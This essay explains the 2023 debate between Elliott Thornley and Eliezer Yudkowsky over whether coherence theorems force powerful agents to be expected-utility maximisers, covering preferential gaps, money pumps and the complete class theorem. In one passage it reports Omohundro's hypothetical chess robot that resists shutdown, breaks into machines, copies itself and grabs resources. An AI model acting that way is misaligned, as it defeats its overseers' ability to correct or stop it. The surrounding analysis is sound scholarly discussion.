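# Are there coherence theorems for powerful agents? The "no such theorems" thesis, the rock and other test cases

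## The claim, the exchange of 2023 and the terms it uses

In decision theory and in writing about artificial intelligence, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent which never works against its own preferences must behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Such a maximiser chooses as though it gave every possible outcome a fixed number, weighted the numbers by probability and took the option with the highest average. People who worry about advanced AI have used such arguments since 2007, often citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove the point. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the argument, disagreed, and over the next two weeks they debated in public whether a powerful agent could fail to be an expected-utility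 maximiser without harming itself.

The quarrel is partly about words, so the words come first.

### Preferences, lotteries and loss

An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its preferences are comparisons between those options. A diner who would take the soup over the salad, but not the salad over the soup, strictly prefers the soup. Decision theorists usually start from a weaker relation, "at least as preferred as", and use it to define the others. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other. The definitions also allow for neither being at least as preferred as the other, and much of the dispute concerns that case.

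Most real options carry some risk. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A commuter whose bus runs late one day in five faces a lottery every morning, with a 0.8 probability of arriving on time and a 0.2 probability of arriving late. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome at probability 1.

Suppose that the commuter's utility is 10 for arriving on time by bus, 0 for arriving late by bus, and 7 for arriving on time by taxi, which costs more. The expected utility of the bus is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she takes the bus. If the bus ran late two days in five, its expected utility would drop to 6 and she would take the taxi. The two options are equally good when the bus is 70 per cent reliable. The theory constrains her choices because the utilities stay fixed when the probabilities change. A commuter who took the taxi when the bus was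 80 per cent reliable, and the bus when it was 60 per cent reliable, would fit fixed utilities only if she liked being late at least as much as being on time.

An agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser when some probabilities and some utility function fit its preferences or choices, whether or not it calculates with them. Someone who takes the bus in dry weather and a taxi in the rain, purely out of habit, is representable if an onlooker can find probabilities and utilities that match the habit. How much this rules out depends on what the onlooker may count as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives an extreme case, in which any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other. Representability rules out nothing when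 outcomes are defined this finely, so it becomes a real constraint only once someone has fixed what the agent's preferences are about.

A dominated strategy is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The standard is the agent's own, not anyone else's view of what is sensible. A shopper who pays for express delivery when ordinary post would have brought the same parcel on the same morning has followed a dominated strategy if she cares only about her money and the parcel, but not if she also likes chatting to the courier.

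One way to show that an agent is open to domination is to build a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, borrows its illustration from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A traveller would rather be in San Francisco than in San Jose, rather in Oakland than in San Francisco, and rather in San Jose than in Oakland. Every taxi ride takes her somewhere she prefers, and after three rides she is back where she began with three fares gone. She could have stayed put and kept the money. (This assumes that her preferences are about cities and cash. A traveller who simply enjoys taxis has lost nothing.)

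### Four axioms, and a test for the first of them

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: "at least as preferred as" carries over along a chain, so that if it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z.
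- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it also strictly prefers any gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the gamble that puts Y in X's place at the same odds, so long as X's chance is above zero and below one.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it strictly prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

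This is a representation theorem. An agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser over those lotteries if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem does not involve loss.

Completeness looks like the least demanding of the four, because it at first seems that an agent offered two options can only prefer the first, prefer the second, or not mind which it gets. Thornley argues that "not minding" covers two different attitudes, and that we can tell them apart by adding a small bonus to one option.

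Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollars. If it is indifferent between them, adding one dollar to the first pot will make it strictly prefer that pot, and removing one dollar instead will make it strictly prefer the second. Any improvement or worsening of one option, however small, turns indifference into a strict preference. Economists and philosophers call the small improvement a sweetening and the small worsening a souring.

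An agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If a dollar is added to the egg, the agent quite possibly still does not prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, even though it prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. If so, the agent has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is made slightly better or worse. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

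No utility function can fit these preferences. Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent has no strict preference between A and B, so they must have the same utility. It strictly prefers A+ to A, so A+ must have a higher utility than A, and therefore than B. But then the agent should strictly prefer A+ to B, and it does not.

Even if an agent has to pick something, its choice need not reveal a preference. A person who tosses a coin between the egg and the album may be indifferent or may have a gap, and an onlooker has to vary the offer to find out which. If a dollar is added to the egg, an indifferent agent takes the egg every time, while an agent with a gap may still take either. Doubts about completeness are much older than the dispute over AI. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

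### The coherence argument

Thornley set out the argument he was attacking in three steps:

1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

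The word "liable" in the first step means that there are situations in which an agent with odd preferences would lose something by its own standards. Nobody claims that the agent must ever actually lose anything. The claim is also that an agent clever enough to notice that it is liable to such losses would change to avoid them.

The idea seems to go back to Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement causes systems to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He explained the mechanism more plainly in a talk from the same year, which Self-Aware Systems (2007) published. Engineers build AI from neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem-provers and much else, but he argued that the starting point makes no difference. On his account, a self-improving system will try to remove its own irrationalities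 and vulnerabilities, by which he meant ways it could suffer loss or even death, and this pushes every such system towards the same small class of "rational economic" agents. One can then predict what such an agent will do by finding the action that raises its expected utility most.

Ten years later Yudkowsky gave the argument the form in which most people in AI safety know it. He began *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital, by asking why anyone should bring expected utility into a discussion of advanced AI, given that its popularity in textbooks proves nothing. He answered that many separate mathematical results point to the same structure, in which agents that avoid "shooting themselves in the foot" in some sense have a corresponding property of consistent decision-makers. The Arbital entry puts the inference most simply by saying that if no consistent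 preference ordering fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be executing dominated strategies.

People who worry about AI want to know something about machines that do not exist yet and whose design nobody can foresee. An argument that derived a definite mathematical description of a system's choices from the mere fact that it is good at avoiding losses would give them somewhere to start. The behavior they expected of such systems alarmed them. Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built to play chess and wrote that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. This behavior would follow from the nature of a system that pursues a goal, without anyone programming it in. For example, the robot would resist being turned off because it cannot win games once it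 is off.

There is a gap between the argument's third step and that robot, because being representable by some utility function is not the same as being goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explained goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that coherence does not imply goal-directedness. Grace disagreed, as her title indicates. AI Impacts grants Shah's logical point, and adds that the argument applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, so it may exert no pressure on some entities.

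Thornley left that debate to one side. His target was the first step, which both camps had mostly let pass.

### The exchange

Thornley published his post on 20 February 2023, having written it during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He compared the results that other writers had cited as coherence theorems, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with the statement that the argument needs, and concluded that none of them matches it. In an appendix he quoted fourteen texts in which he found the mistake, including both of Omohundro's papers, Yudkowsky's essay and Grace's reply to Shah. He also considered money-pump arguments, which might have established the same claim in another way, and held that they rest on assumptions about the agent's behaviour that an advanced agent could easily fail to meet.

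Many of the first replies were about the title. Several readers objected that the cited theorems are real theorems, that they plainly concern coherence in some sense, and that it was perverse to define the term so narrowly that nothing falls under it. Thornley answered that people could use the label however they liked, but the argument would still fail, because its first step is false on the narrow definition, and on a looser one, where the first step may well be true, the conclusion no longer follows from it. This is a fair reply to the complaint about the argument, though it does less to answer the complaint about the title.

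On 28 February Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem. He offered one money pump against agents with intransitive preferences and another against agents with incomplete ones, and proposed combining them with the complete class theorem. That theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, states that under certain conditions the undominated decision rules are those that maximise expected utility for some prior. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possible states of the world before it observes anything. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, Wald's theorem concerns domination. Thornley replied that the first pump establishes only a condition weaker than transitivity, that an agent can escape the second by remembering what it has turned down, and that Wald's theorem does not apply without completeness.

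Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He asked how any of this avoided a dominated strategy, and said that representability did not matter at all, only domination. Thornley thought this could not be right, because the prediction at issue was that advanced agents will be expected-utility maximisers or will look like them. An agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser to do either.

On 1 March, Yudkowsky wrote that one could just as well point to a rock and announce that the complete class theorem does not apply to it because it has no preferences about anything. He asked how Thornley's argument was any different, and where there was a powerful, future-steering thing that is not dominated and that nobody can view as Bayesian (as choosing by expected utility from a prior that it updates on evidence). Thornley thought the rock was a poor example because it counts as indifferent between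 all options and so has complete preferences. He instead offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with three options: A, B, and A−, a slightly worse version of A. The agent strictly prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. Thornley added that he did not expect this example to satisfy Yudkowsky.

On 7 March Yudkowsky asked for an example of something the agent actually does, given its stated preferences and a couple of different sense inputs, that could be called incoherent and yet not dominated. The discussion then stalled over the meaning of "incoherent". One participant noted that the argument was circular if the word only meant "not maximising expected utility". The reply appealed to the rock again, and the exchange ended there.

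Thornley had described a set of preferences, and Yudkowsky had asked for an example of behavior. Both were reasonable, but a description of preferences does not show what an agent will do when someone makes it an offer, and, as the egg and the album show, a single choice does not reveal what the agent prefers. A useful test case has to specify both the preferences and the behavior, and whether the agent loses anything.

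It also has to be clear which question the case is a test of, because at least three were in play at once.

We can look up what people have proved to find out whether any theorem has the content that the argument's first step requires. People disagree about this less than the tone of the exchange suggests. One of Thornley's more persistent critics eventually agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, but still found the definition strange.

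One good example would show that an agent can avoid every dominated strategy and still not be representable as an expected-utility maximiser, and Yudkowsky was right to ask for one. The absence of a theorem ruling out such agents does not show that they exist, since an unproved claim may still be true.

An agent that avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility might still be unlike any powerful agent we would expect to see, or differ only trivially from an expected-utility maximiser. It might, for instance, maximise expected utility in everything except one trivial comparison that never comes up. Some of Thornley's critics thought his agents were of this second kind. He replied that an agent can have any number of preferential gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently from an expected-utility maximiser. But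 he also allowed that people who set out to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, may well end up with something very close to an expected-utility maximiser. He denied that theorems and money pumps make it likely that a powerful agent which starts out different will later turn itself into one.

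## What the cited theorems prove, and the complete class theorem in detail

Most theorems people cite for the coherence argument, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not involve loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, so the commuter has to know that her bus runs late one day in five.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage did without that assumption. He started from preferences between acts whose results depend on facts the agent does not know, and proved that if these preferences satisfy his axioms, some probabilities and utility function together fit them. An onlooker can infer the agent's probabilities from its choices. The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. As the philosopher Johanna Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes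 all as propositions, which are things that can be true or false. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are both representation theorems, and neither involves a dominated strategy.

The physicist Richard Cox showed that degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities. His theorem does not involve preferences or losses.

Dutch book results do involve losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a net loss. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it will not. Suppose she will also pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects exactly one dollar either way. In general, a bookmaker can guarantee an agent a loss if and only if the agent's degrees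 of belief break the rules of probability. A companion result shows that an agent that changes its beliefs in response to evidence can avoid a Dutch book only if it updates by conditional probability.

Both results constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Someone may have flawless probabilities and still have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) also questions Dutch book arguments because they in effect define belief as willingness to bet. The two are not literally the same, so these arguments need extra assumptions that must be defended in another way.

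An appendix to Omohundro's 2007 paper gives its own derivation of expected utility, which is meant to start from the avoidance of vulnerabilities and assume no axioms. Thornley found two gaps in it. First, Omohundro ruled out circular preferences and then treated the remaining preferences as a complete ranking, which they need not be. Second, for choices between lotteries, he relied on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Green, who had assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence.

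Only the complete class theorem remains, and it is the one result on the list that ties domination to expected utility.

### A market stall

Suppose a stallholder must choose her stock the evening before, and the next day will be either wet or sunny. If we write her utility for a wet day first and for a sunny day second, umbrellas give her (3, 0), sun hats (0, 3) and newspapers (1, 1). Because these numbers are utilities, an even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5 to her.

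Neither of the other two stocks dominates newspapers, since umbrellas do worse in the sun and hats do worse in the rain. But she could also toss a fair coin and stock umbrellas on heads and hats on tails. On a wet day, this gives her an even chance of 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5. On a sunny day, the average is also 1.5. The coin toss's expected payoffs of (1.5, 1.5) beat the (1, 1) from newspapers in both kinds of weather, and she can see this without knowing anything about the weather.

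A stallholder who maximises expected utility would never choose newspapers either. Let *p* be the probability she gives to a wet day. Umbrellas are worth 3*p*, hats 3(1 − *p*) and newspapers 1. For newspapers to be the best choice, 3*p* and 3(1 − *p*) must both be no more than 1. The first condition requires *p* to be at most 1/3 and the second requires it to be at least 2/3, so no value of *p* satisfies both.

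Now suppose that newspapers sell better and pay (2, 2). No mixture dominates them any longer. A dominating mixture would have to pay at least 2 in each kind of weather and more than 2 in one of them, for a total above 4. Umbrellas and hats each total 3 across the two kinds of weather, and newspapers total 4, so no mixture can total more than 4. Newspapers are now best under any prior from 1/3 to 2/3, because umbrellas are no better when *p* is at most 2/3 and hats are no better when *p* is at least 1/3.

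The theorem generalises this match. No prior made newspapers best while they were dominated, but a range of priors did once they were undominated. Demski makes the same point with payoffs of (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). The middle option is not best under any prior, though it looks safe, because an even mixture of the other two has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each state.

Statisticians would call each of the stallholder's options a decision rule, meaning a plan that specifies what the agent does after every observation it might make. So far she has observed nothing, but suppose she sees an evening forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, in wet and sunny weather alike. She could then follow the rule "umbrellas if the forecast is wet, hats if it is sunny". On a wet day she has umbrellas with probability 0.8, so her expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the calculation is the same for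 a sunny day. The rule therefore has expected payoffs (2.4, 2.4) and dominates always selling newspapers.

The forecast also shows where Bayesian updating comes from. If the stallholder starts with an even prior, then after a forecast of rain Bayes's rule puts the probability of a wet day at 0.8, so umbrellas are worth 2.4 to her, newspapers 2 and hats 0.6. If she updates and then takes the best option, she does exactly what the plan specified. In general, anyone who picks the best complete plan for a given prior acts as though they had updated that prior on what they saw. That is why Yudkowsky could use the theorem to ask for an example of something powerful that nobody can view as Bayesian.

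A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. The set of all rules is trivially a complete class, so the definition is only interesting when the set is small. Wald showed that under certain conditions the rules that are best for some prior form a complete class. In the stall example, newspapers at (1, 1) are outside this class and are dominated by the coin toss, which is in the class because under an even prior it ties with umbrellas and hats for the highest expected value, 1.5.

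### From "undominated" to "best for some prior"

One half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a rule maximizes expected utility for a prior that gives every state positive probability. A rule that dominated it would yield at least as much utility in every state and more in at least one, so the dominating rule would have higher expected utility for the same prior, which is impossible.

The other half uses a graph to construct a prior for an agent that may never have had one. Each rule is a point, with its wet-day result on the horizontal axis and its sunny-day result on the vertical axis. Umbrellas are at (3, 0), hats at (0, 3), and newspapers, in their better-selling version, at (2, 2). Choosing between two rules by a fair coin toss gives the midpoint of the line joining them, and a biased coin gives a point nearer to one end. All the possible mixtures of the three rules fill the triangle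 with these corners.

Suppose we shade everything above and to the right of (2, 2). Any rule in the shaded quarter would dominate newspapers, which are undominated, so the triangle and the shaded quarter do not overlap. Neither shape has dents or holes, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, we can draw a straight line with the triangle on one side and the shaded quarter on the other. This line passes through (2, 2).

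That line gives the prior. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the shaded quarter. So its equation has the form *a* × (wet result) + *b* × (sunny result) = *c*, where neither *a* nor *b* is negative and at least one is positive. The left-hand side is at most *c* for every available rule, and exactly *c* for newspapers. Dividing *a* and *b* by their sum makes them add up to 1, so they have the form of probabilities. The left-hand side is then an expected utility, and no available rule has a higher one than newspapers.

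Several lines work in this case. The line with equal weights gives a prior of 1/2. Tilting it about the corner at (2, 2) until it lies flat against one side of the triangle or the other gives a prior of 1/3 or 2/3, the limits found above by algebra. The same proof works for three states, where the drawing becomes a solid and the line becomes a plane, and for more states, where no drawing is possible.

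### What the proof needs

The proof takes for granted that there is a number for each result in each state. Without these numbers there are no points to plot. The stallholder must be able to say how good it is to have umbrellas on a wet day, how good it is to have newspapers on a wet day, and how the two compare. If she has a preferential gap between two results on the same wet day, no position on the horizontal axis is right for both of them. This is what Thornley meant when he replied that the theorem does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences. An agent like that can still pick a dominated plan, or avoid one, but the drawing that turns "undominated" into "best for some prior" never gets started. (One could give it several utility functions and one axis for each, which changes what the weights mean.)

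The theorem assumes the utilities within each state and derives only the weights across states, which is less than people often suppose. Anyone who wants to derive both probabilities and utilities from the avoidance of loss needs another source for the utilities.

Demski tried to replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the agent has only an order of preference within each state and no numbers. Applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem inside each state gives the numbers, and the argument then proceeds as before. This requires their four axioms, but he argues that two of them, independence and continuity, can be dropped. To drop independence, he treats the coin that produces a mixture as part of the world, so that "wet and heads" and "wet and tails" become separate states. An agent that prefers X to Y, but takes a gamble containing Y over the same gamble with X in its place, could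 then replace Y with X in the heads states and lose nothing in the others, so its choice was dominated. To drop continuity, he cites a result by the mathematician Marcus Pivato, though some utilities may then be infinite. He sketched all this in a few paragraphs and promised a longer write-up. Even if every step works, the argument still assumes completeness and transitivity.

The theorem also depends on mixing options, which is easy to do with a coin. Without a coin, the stallholder with newspapers at (1, 1) has an undominated option that no prior recommends. Whether this is an example of what Yudkowsky asked for depends on where the numbers came from. If her choices between other lotteries have already fixed them, she is undominated and no prior fits. If not, we know only that on a wet day she ranks umbrellas above newspapers and newspapers above hats. An onlooker could then just as well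 score newspapers at 2, and would find a prior that fits her choice.

The last condition is that the set of rules be finite, apart from mixing, or else suitably closed. Suppose that for every number below 1 there is a rule that yields that number in both states, but no rule yields 1. Then every rule is dominated by a slightly better one and none is best for any prior, so there are no Bayesian rules to form a complete class. Demski considers only finitely many states and observations for this kind of reason, and notes that the case for Bayesianism in particular is weaker with unbounded sets. Someone could exploit that weakness with a bet on a number that has no upper limit.

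### Priors that contain a zero

Thornley states a slightly stronger version of the theorem than the drawing supports. He says a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for a prior that gives positive probability to every possible set of circumstances. The separating line guarantees only that no weight is negative, so some weights could be zero.

For finitely many basic rules and their mixtures, his wording is correct. The available points then form a shape with straight edges and corners. A vertical line, which gives sunny weather no weight, might touch this shape along a vertical edge. Every point on that edge except the top one is dominated, because the top one does equally well when it is wet and better when it is sunny. At the top corner the next edge leans away to the left, so the line can tilt slightly, giving sunny weather some weight, without cutting into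 the shape.

Suppose the available points fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (1, 1), and an agent picks the rightmost point, (2, 1). No other point in the disc gives as much as 2 in the first state, so nothing dominates it. But because a disc has no corners, the vertical line is the only straight line that touches it at (2, 1), so (2, 1) is best only under a prior that gives the second state a probability of zero. An agent that gave the second state even a small probability would do better to move slightly up the rim. Moving to roughly (1.995, 1.1), for example, loses 0.005 in the first state and gains 0.1 in the second.

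The commenter jessicata raised the same problem against the original version of Demski's proof, using a forecaster who must announce the probability *q* that a coin will land heads. The penalty is *q*² if it lands tails and (1 − *q*)² if it lands heads. Announcing zero is undominated, because every other announcement does worse when the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who thought heads had any chance would announce that chance instead. Demski agreed, explained that he had assumed a strict inequality where the geometrical result he used gives only a weak one, and changed the post.

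The revised wording errs slightly in the other direction, because it equates being undominated with being best for some prior, even a prior that gives some states zero probability. Suppose the stallholder is certain of rain and can have either (3, 0) or (3, 1). Both are best by her prior, but the second dominates the first. For the finite case, it is safe to say that every undominated rule is best for some prior, and that every rule that is best for a prior giving every state positive probability is undominated.

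This matters little to the dispute about AI, because an agent that gives some state a probability of zero still maximises expected utility. But it shows how much the theorem's exact content depends on its conditions, which most essays that cite it leave out.

### What the weights are weights of

The proof compares the stallholder's results only within the same weather, never a wet day's result with a sunny day's. So it doesn't show that the prior it produces is her opinion about the weather or, more generally, what an agent believes.

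So we can multiply all the sunny-day numbers by ten without changing anything the proof uses. Umbrellas now pay (3, 0), hats (0, 30) and newspapers (2, 20). Every comparison within a state stays the same, even between lotteries, and the same rules dominate one another. But newspapers are now best when the probability of rain is between 5/6 and 20/21, instead of between 1/3 and 2/3. The same choice fits a stallholder who thinks rain is about as likely as not, and one who is nearly sure of rain but for whom sunny days matter ten times as much. The weight the proof finds for each state combines the state's probability with the scale of its utilities, and we cannot separate the two from her choice of stock alone.

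Savage could separate them because he assumed more. As Thoma describes his approach, an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, so its value does not depend on the state in which it occurs. If a result is worth the same in rain and in sunshine, the scale is fixed across states and only the probability can vary. The complete class theorem does not require this, which makes it more general but makes the prior it yields less meaningful.

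Demski reinterprets the states as people and the rules as things the group might do together. This works because the proof never uses the fact that the states are ways the world might be. A choice is then undominated if no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off, and the weights measure how much each member's interests count. Under this interpretation, the result is close to a theorem about utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi. On Demski's account, the complete class theorem is really about compromise between different preference relations, and uncertainty about the world is one case of such compromise.

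In the comments, jessicata made the related point that the proof shows one can describe an undominated choice as maximising a weighted sum, but not that the agent reached it that way. Her example was Nash bargaining, which picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. The result is always undominated, so some weights always fit it, but the method does not start from any weights. She added that this also works as a criticism of Bayesianism, and Demski basically agreed.

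How serious the criticism is depends on how many of an agent's choices one considers together. Suppose the stallholder runs two stalls on the same day. At the first, umbrellas and hats pay (3, 0) and (0, 3) as before. At the second, umbrellas pay double, so the options are (6, 0) and (0, 3). She has no opinion about the weather and tosses a coin at each stall, which also maximises the product of the two expected payoffs there. She gets (1.5, 1.5) at the first stall and (3, 1.5) at the second. Both results are undominated, but the first fits a prior probability of rain of 1/2 and the second fits 1/3. Her behaviour at each stall is therefore consistent with being a Bayesian, but no single prior fits both.

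Together, though, the two coin tosses pay (4.5, 3). If her takings add up across stalls, stocking hats at the first stall and umbrellas at the second would have paid (6, 3), which is better in the rain and no worse in the sun. The theorem hardly constrains her if it is applied to each stall separately, because each choice can use a different prior. But her whole plan for the day has to fit a single prior, and tossing two coins is then a mistake by her own standards. An agent that satisfies the theorem's conditions, and whose decisions all bear on the same uncertain facts, therefore has a reason to act on one consistent set of weights, even if it is unclear how far those weights are beliefs.

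### What to call such a theorem

Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem implying that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as an expected-utility maximiser, with no further condition on the agent. None of the cited theorems meets that definition. The representation theorems are not about dominated strategies, the Dutch book results are not about preferences, and the complete class theorem needs a condition that the definition does not allow.

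Some readers objected to the standard itself. Adele Lopez preferred Yudkowsky's looser 2017 formula, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids shooting itself in the foot in some particular sense has some corresponding consistency property. The LessWrong administrator habryka compared the term "coherence theorem" to "voting theorem". He argued that it names a rough category, and that its definition should not depend on whether people use the theorems in good arguments. This seems right as a point about words. Arrow's impossibility theorem would still be a voting theorem even if everyone who cited it in debates about electoral reform had misused it.

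Thornley replied that the argument fails on either definition, which is easy to check by filling in the blanks of the looser formula. Dutch books and probabilities yield a true theorem, but it does not concern preferences. If the blanks are filled with dominated strategies and expected utility instead, no theorem matches the result unless one adds a condition. About a year later, Thornley wrote that no one had disputed this part of his case.

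Rohin Shah came closest to doing so, in the comments under Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley, who posts as EJT, had contrasted theorems with money-pump arguments, saying that the arguments need substantive assumptions. Shah replied that theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y", and asked what X was if not an assumption. He proved a small theorem to make his point.

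Suppose an agent has a price for every move between possible worlds, positive if it would pay to move and negative if someone would have to pay it. Suppose also that nobody can pump the agent, meaning that no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from one world to a second, and pay again to go from the second to a third, then it must demand at least the sum of those two prices to go from the third back to the first. A traveller who pays $5 to get from San Jose to San Francisco and $5 more to get to Oakland must therefore want at least $10 to return to San Jose.

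Thornley accepted that this is a theorem about exploitation, but replied that it rules out only preferences that run in a circle. An agent can avoid circles and still be far from maximising expected utility. The agent that prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has a preferential gap between either of these and the album, has no such circle. Shah listed completeness among his set-up's implicit assumptions, because the agent has a price for every move. Yet even his prices allow something very like a gap. An agent that demanded a dollar to swap the egg for the album, and also a dollar to swap the album for the egg, would pass his test because it never loses money on a round trip. No fixed values for the egg and the album fit those prices, because if the album were worth a dollar less than the egg, the agent should be willing to pay a dollar for the second swap.

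Shah had the stronger argument about the form of theorems, because any money-pump argument becomes a theorem once someone writes all its assumptions into the "suppose" clause. But the coherence argument still depends on whether advanced agents satisfy those assumptions, and no theorem can settle that.

The next day Shah granted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, though he thought the definition made for poor teaching. They agreed that the complete class theorem supports the weaker claim that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as an expected-utility maximiser. (Even this slightly overstates the theorem, because a complete and transitive ranking supplies an order, not numbers that one may average.) They still disagreed about how bad it was that writers had left out the condition that preferences be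 complete and transitive. Shah thought this was a harmless simplification of the kind that always happens when someone puts mathematics into English. Thornley thought it was far from harmless, because completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms, and so a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

Thornley has the stronger case here. A writer can leave out a condition only if every reader would grant it, and people had doubted completeness since at least 1962. An argument that assumes completeness also gives no reason to expect it. Thornley added that agents that can't be represented as expected-utility maximisers can still be dangerous.

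Cole Wyeth offered a defense of the omission: wanting something requires having complete preferences, so an argument about agents that want things does not need to list completeness as a separate condition. If this is a definition, it makes the coherence argument simpler to state, but one would still have to show that advanced agents will want things in this demanding sense. It also doesn't fit the ordinary use of "want" very well, since the person who cannot rank the egg against the album may want both badly and would be upset to lose either.

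## A rock

Yudkowsky brought up the rock to show that Thornley's reasoning proves too much. If the complete class theorem doesn't apply to an agent because its preferences are incomplete, then it doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences. Neither does any other theorem that starts from an agent's preferences. But this doesn't show that a powerful agent can do without consistent preferences, because a rock doesn't steer the future. So we can't conclude anything about agents that do steer the future just from knowing that a theorem doesn't apply to some agent.

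His second and better point was that there are things between agents and rocks that lack preferences about various matters, and that Thornley's defence seemed to consist of pointing to such things and then refusing to say that they are dominated. The standard for domination is the agent's own preferences, so swapping one option for another doesn't count as a loss if the agent has no preference between them. A woman who swaps her car for a bicycle has made herself worse off if she preferred the car, but not if she had no preference between the two. A defender can explain each further swap the same way, until she has no preferences left and no swap can make her worse off.

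Yudkowsky also held that a thing is dominated both when it passes up free money and when someone pumps money out of it. A rock passes up all free money, but this is a loss only if the rock would rather have the money. One participant replied that a preferential gap doesn't make an agent passive in this way. A person with no preference between an apple and a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. She might refuse a banana and a few cents, but dealers also buy at lower prices than they sell at, and an expected-utility maximiser that is unsure what things are worth may do the same.

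### Indifferent to everything

Thornley answered that Yudkowsky was "pushing towards the wrong limit". One can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number, fits these preferences. If that number is 5, every lottery has an expected utility of 5, so whatever happens to the rock is tied for best. The preferences also satisfy the four axioms. They are complete and transitive because every lottery is at least as preferred as every other. Independence and continuity constrain only agents that strictly prefer one thing to another, and the rock never does. The rock is also consistent with the complete class theorem, because if we plotted its options as we plotted the stallholder's, they would all fall on a single point, and every prior would make every option best.

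So the rock can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and it never pursues a dominated strategy. It is not a counterexample to the first step of the coherence argument.

The sweetening test shows why we cannot find a gap in a rock. Adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg could reveal a gap only because the agent preferred the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. Nothing is an improvement for a rock, so we cannot apply the test. A gap requires at least three options and a strict preference between two of them. If we remove an agent's strict preferences one by one, its gaps eventually disappear too, and what remains is compatible with complete preferences.

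The rock can also be described as making no comparisons at all, so that no option is at least as preferred as any other. This description violates the completeness axiom as written, even though the sweetening test still shows no gap. The rock does the same thing under both descriptions, so no offer could be used to distinguish them. A participant in the thread remarked that the rock is undominated either way, but incoherent if you view it as having no preferences and coherent if you give it a constant utility function, which makes it "just a fancy Rorschach test".

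Thornley is right that a utility function fits the rock, but this does not answer Yudkowsky's second point. A rock that is indifferent to everything is exactly as safe from loss as a rock with no preferences, because neither prefers any outcome to another.

### How much an agent with gaps can steer

Counting strict preferences illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint. Two options, A and B, and a slightly worse version of each, A− and B−, form six pairs. A rock has no strict preference in any pair. An agent that prefers only A to A− and B to B− has a strict preference in two pairs, and an agent that strictly ranks all four options has one in all six. Each strict preference makes one swap count as a loss, because the agent would give up the option it prefers for the other. There are therefore six possible losing swaps for the agent with a full ranking, two for the agent with gaps, and none for the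 rock.

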